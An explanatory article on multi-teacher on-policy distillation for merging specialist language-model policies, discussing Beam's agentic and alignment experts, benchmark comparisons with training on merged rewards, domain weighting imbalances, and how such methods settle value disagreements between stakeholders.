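In 2026, developers of several large language models merged policies by multi-teacher distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate several specialists. Unlike a product of policies, the student takes no more compute to run than one specialist of the same size.

### How the method works

Developers make a copy of one model for each type of task, such as mathematics, coding or conversation. They train each copy by reinforcement learning on the rewards for its own tasks. The trained copies then become the teachers, and their parameters stay fixed.

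The student usually starts from the same model or a close relative. It writes its own response to each prompt. The developers run that response through the teacher assigned to that type of task to get the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every point. They then adjust the student to move its probabilities toward the teacher's.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, write the quantity to minimize as

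Σᵢ αᵢ × E[Σₜ KL(student ‖ teacher i)].

The expectation is over prompts of type i and the student's responses to them, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of a response. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and each KL term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.

A student that minimized this objective perfectly would copy each teacher on that teacher's prompts, whatever the weights. The weights matter only because real students have limited capacity and training time. They do not measure how much one teacher's values should count relative to another's.

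### Who uses it and why

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the models built this way. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including specialists in human preference, safety and declining to answer. At this stage, Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 learned only from the teachers' probabilities, while MiMo's method can also add rewards for correct results.

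One reason developers give for the method is that a teacher gives guidance at every token, while a reward is typically one number for a whole response. The Solar report adds that a student trained only on answers written by its teachers gets no guidance in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. But it attributes this effect to averaging parameters and to training on examples from one domain after another, so the effect is not an argument against training on merged rewards.

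### An agentic expert and an alignment expert

The clearest case involving values is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained two teachers, an agentic expert that learned mathematics, science, coding and other long tasks that require tools, and an alignment expert that learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness.

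These four aims often conflict, and Reflection settled the conflicts before distillation. It ranked its principles, with safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant at the top, accuracy and instruction following next, and helpfulness last. It also built some trade-offs into the rewards. On factual questions, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the expert does best by answering only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If declining earned 0.8, the threshold would be 80%.

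Reflection also removed some disagreement between people at this stage. Five annotators compared each pair of conversational responses, and Reflection averaged the three who agreed most. This removes careless labels, but it can also remove the preferences of a minority of two in five who consistently want something else.

For each response the student wrote, Reflection chose one expert to score it, with these probabilities:

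| Type of task | Agentic expert | Alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use that needs both experts | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following and long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, safety, identity and knowing when to decline | 0% | 100% |

The student kept most of what both experts had learned. It beat the agentic expert on six of ten tests of coding, mathematics and science. Its largest loss was on a software engineering test, where it scored 40.2 against the expert's 43.4. On a test of reasoning over long documents, where both experts had supervised it, the student scored 78.7, against 66.3 for the agentic expert and 78.0 for the alignment expert.

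Safety changed in a less controlled way. Reinforcement learning improved the alignment expert's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then partly reversed both changes, by 4.4% and 9.9%. Many users would welcome the result, but Reflection did not get it by choosing a new weight for safety. The student may not have fully learned the alignment expert's behavior, or training on the agentic expert's tasks may have interfered. Beam's objective also averages over all the tokens in a batch, which gives a long coding session more influence than a short refusal.

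Reflection also checked for what it calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning performance. But models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert had taught. If the student applies a value only when a prompt resembles that expert's training data, it may not apply the value to a mixed request.

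### Comparisons with training on all the rewards at once

Beam's results compare the student with its teachers. To compare the two orders of merging, researchers also need a model trained on all the rewards together. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, trained one with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and instruction following. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, used four kinds of puzzle, with teachers of 4 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The table gives average scores:

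| Study | Teachers on their own tasks | Standard distillation | All rewards at once | The study's improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 32.35 | 28.05 | 28.96 | 31.24 |
| Park and colleagues | 44.65 | 43.10 | 47.68 | 58.77 |

In both studies, training on all the rewards beat standard distillation. Park and colleagues explain why distillation levels off near the teachers' average. The KL term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the training pulls the student back even when it has found something better. This limit matters most when the student is larger than its teachers, as it was here. (Their scores for trained students are averages over five points in training, so they partly reflect how fast each method learns.)

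Their alternative, reverse distillation, trains the student on the rewards and uses the teachers only to speed up learning. At each token, it measures how reinforcement learning changed the teacher's preferences. It then enlarges by up to 50% whatever part of the student's reward-driven update lies along that change, in either direction, and leaves the rest of the update alone. Since the method only rescales updates that come from the rewards, the target is still the merged reward. The best result in the table therefore comes from a method that merges rewards before optimization, with help from separately trained policies.

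Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to study skills beyond the training tasks. Across their mathematics experiments, distilled students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kinds of problem they had trained on. On harder competition problems, students with several teachers scored on average 11.2 points below the starting model, while models trained on all the rewards scored 15.7 points below it.

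The size of these losses depends partly on how Wang and colleagues classified the tests. They counted a test as outside the training range if any specialist scored 97% or less of the starting model's score on it, so the definition builds in some loss among the specialists. This affects the comparison between distillation and merged rewards less, because both used the same tests. Narrow training data also explains part of the loss. When a larger teacher supervised the student and 10% of the prompts came from a broader set of mathematics problems, the student beat the starting model on all five tests.

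Wang and colleagues then tested tasks that combine two skills. Distilled students trailed the best teacher by 18% to 24%. One student that had learned coding and the use of long documents scored 44 on questions about long code, the same as the starting model. Its teachers scored 50 and 58. A model trained on all the rewards scored 46 on that test, but averaged about one point less than distillation across the combined tasks. The teachers in these tests were outside models, not specialists trained from Qwen3-8B, so the comparison also reflects how good those models were.

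Training on merged rewards can clearly outperform distilling specialists when a model learns well from those rewards. In a small arithmetic experiment by the same researchers, distilled students leveled off at 80% to 90% accuracy on new combinations of two operations, and a model trained on all the rewards overtook them. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) likewise finds that training on all the rewards recovers most of the teachers' gains in one student. On this evidence, neither order is better in general, and the result depends on the size of the student, the breadth of the data and how carefully developers balance the domains.

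### Unequal influence between domains

Gao and colleagues traced much of the weakness of standard distillation to that balance. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the training tokens, because its responses averaged 409 tokens while those for mathematics and coding averaged about 10,500. Each token counted equally, so the instruction-following teacher had almost no influence. The distilled model fell furthest behind in instruction following, scoring 6.2 points below a student trained by that teacher alone.

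They first reweighted the tokens so that each domain had a third of the total. This wasn't enough, because the student approached its teachers at different speeds, and the size of the updates depends on the remaining gap. During training, they therefore shifted weight toward the domains with the largest gaps. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before each update instead of reusing old ones. With these changes, the student recovered 83.4% of the specialists' gains, up from 35.6%. Balancing tokens might help training on merged rewards too, so the improvement doesn't show which order is better.

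*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model. Standard distillation recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average gain, and a fuller recipe recovered 97.0%. The recipe averages the loss within each specialist's prompts and then across specialists, so response length and the number of prompts don't determine a specialist's influence. It also starts from an average of all the models' parameters, although that average recovered only 24.1% of the gain by itself.

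The same imbalance would be a fairness problem if the teachers represented people. A group that wanted short, plain answers could be assigned the same weight as a group that wanted long ones but have one twenty-fifth of its influence.

### Dividing tasks is not settling a disagreement

Assigning one teacher to each type of task determines whose values apply in each domain, which can be a good settlement. Suppose Ann and Bo share an assistant that handles cooking and travel, and it can do each Ann's way or Bo's way. Getting her way is worth 10 to Ann in cooking and 1 in travel, and the values are reversed for Bo. If the assistant learns cooking from Ann's teacher and travel from Bo's, each person gets 10. Tossing a coin for each domain would give each person an average of 5.5.

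But someone has to know what each person cares about before assigning topics to teachers, and distillation plays no part in that choice. If Ann and Bo both care mostly about cooking, assigning it to Ann's teacher means the student learns only Ann's preferences about it. Bo's teacher never scores a cooking response, so the student can't learn that he would have accepted a compromise. In Beam's case, the alignment expert never scores the student's ordinary coding tasks.

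Gao and colleagues measured disagreement by having all three teachers score the same tokens. The teachers' highest and lowest probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of about 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. On tokens where the teachers roughly agreed, replacing the assigned teacher with an average of all three lowered the total score by 0.83 points. These results suggest that conflict was not the main obstacle to combining skills, and that a coding teacher adds little to a mathematics answer.

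They are weak evidence about conflicts of value, because a serious conflict may involve very few tokens. If two teachers disagree only about whether a 200-token answer should begin with "Yes" or "No", they differ on just 0.5% of its tokens even though they give opposite answers.

### If two teachers scored the same response

To use distillation for a real disagreement, developers would need a teacher for each stakeholder, trained on the same prompts, and both teachers would have to score the same responses. With a weight of w for Ann and 1 − w for Bo, the student would minimize

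w × KL(student ‖ Ann's teacher) + (1 − w) × KL(student ‖ Bo's teacher).

This equals KL(student ‖ product) plus a constant, so the best student policy is the weighted product of the two teachers' policies. Merging the rewards before training would produce the same policy if the teachers share a KL penalty and a reference model. If C has a reward of 0.7 for each teacher, β is 0.1 and the weights are equal, the student chooses C 79% of the time.

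Choosing one teacher at random for each response, as Reflection did, has the same target. The student generates its response without information about which teacher will score it, so training minimizes the average of the two losses. For Beam's 50–50 tasks, the target is therefore an equally weighted product of its experts, not a policy that picks one of them at random. That product may not maximize any weighted sum of the experts' original rewards, because the experts began reinforcement learning from differently fine-tuned models and were trained with a form of GRPO, which changes the best policy.

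If the student instead learned from answers the teachers had written, half from each, the best student would be an even mixture of the teachers, which gives C only 5% of the time. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also connects the two kinds of training to different ways of combining teachers. It finds that learning from scored responses better preserves a confident expert's preference when the other teachers are indifferent, but can suppress correct responses when a teacher is misleading. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues for the product as a training target because a mixture spreads probability over conflicting options. But when two people have equal claims to a kidney, spreading probability gives each of them a chance.

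For long responses, the result also depends on how the updates are calculated. The KL terms for single tokens, added up over the student's own responses, equal the KL for whole responses, and minimizing that would lead to the whole-response product. But Reflection treats each sampled response as fixed when it calculates an update, so the student learns to match the teachers at each token without accounting for how that token affects the rest of the response. With two teachers, this trains the student toward the token-by-token product, which is biased toward openings that both teachers give high probability.

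Some newer methods let several teachers score the same response, but they are designed to protect skills. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weights each teacher at each token by an estimate of its reliability there. This is sensible when one teacher knows more than another, but reliability does not entitle a person's interests to more weight. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) uses the other teachers to suppress conflicting updates while preserving what the student learns in the target domain.

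*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a rule that sounds fairer. If every teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, or every teacher gives it a lower one, training moves the student's probability in that direction. When the teachers disagree, training follows the assigned teacher unless the update would clearly go against another teacher, in which case it makes no update.

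For Ann and Bo, this rule would suppress the good compromise. Suppose the student starts by giving A, B and C a third each. Both teachers give C less than 5%, because each person has a favorite they like more, so the teachers count as agreeing that C should become less likely. They conflict over A and B, so training leaves those alone. The student ends up giving C about 5%, as the even mixture does. The weighted KL objective avoids this because it accounts for how low a probability each teacher gives each option, and both teachers give the other person's favorite a far lower probability than they give C.
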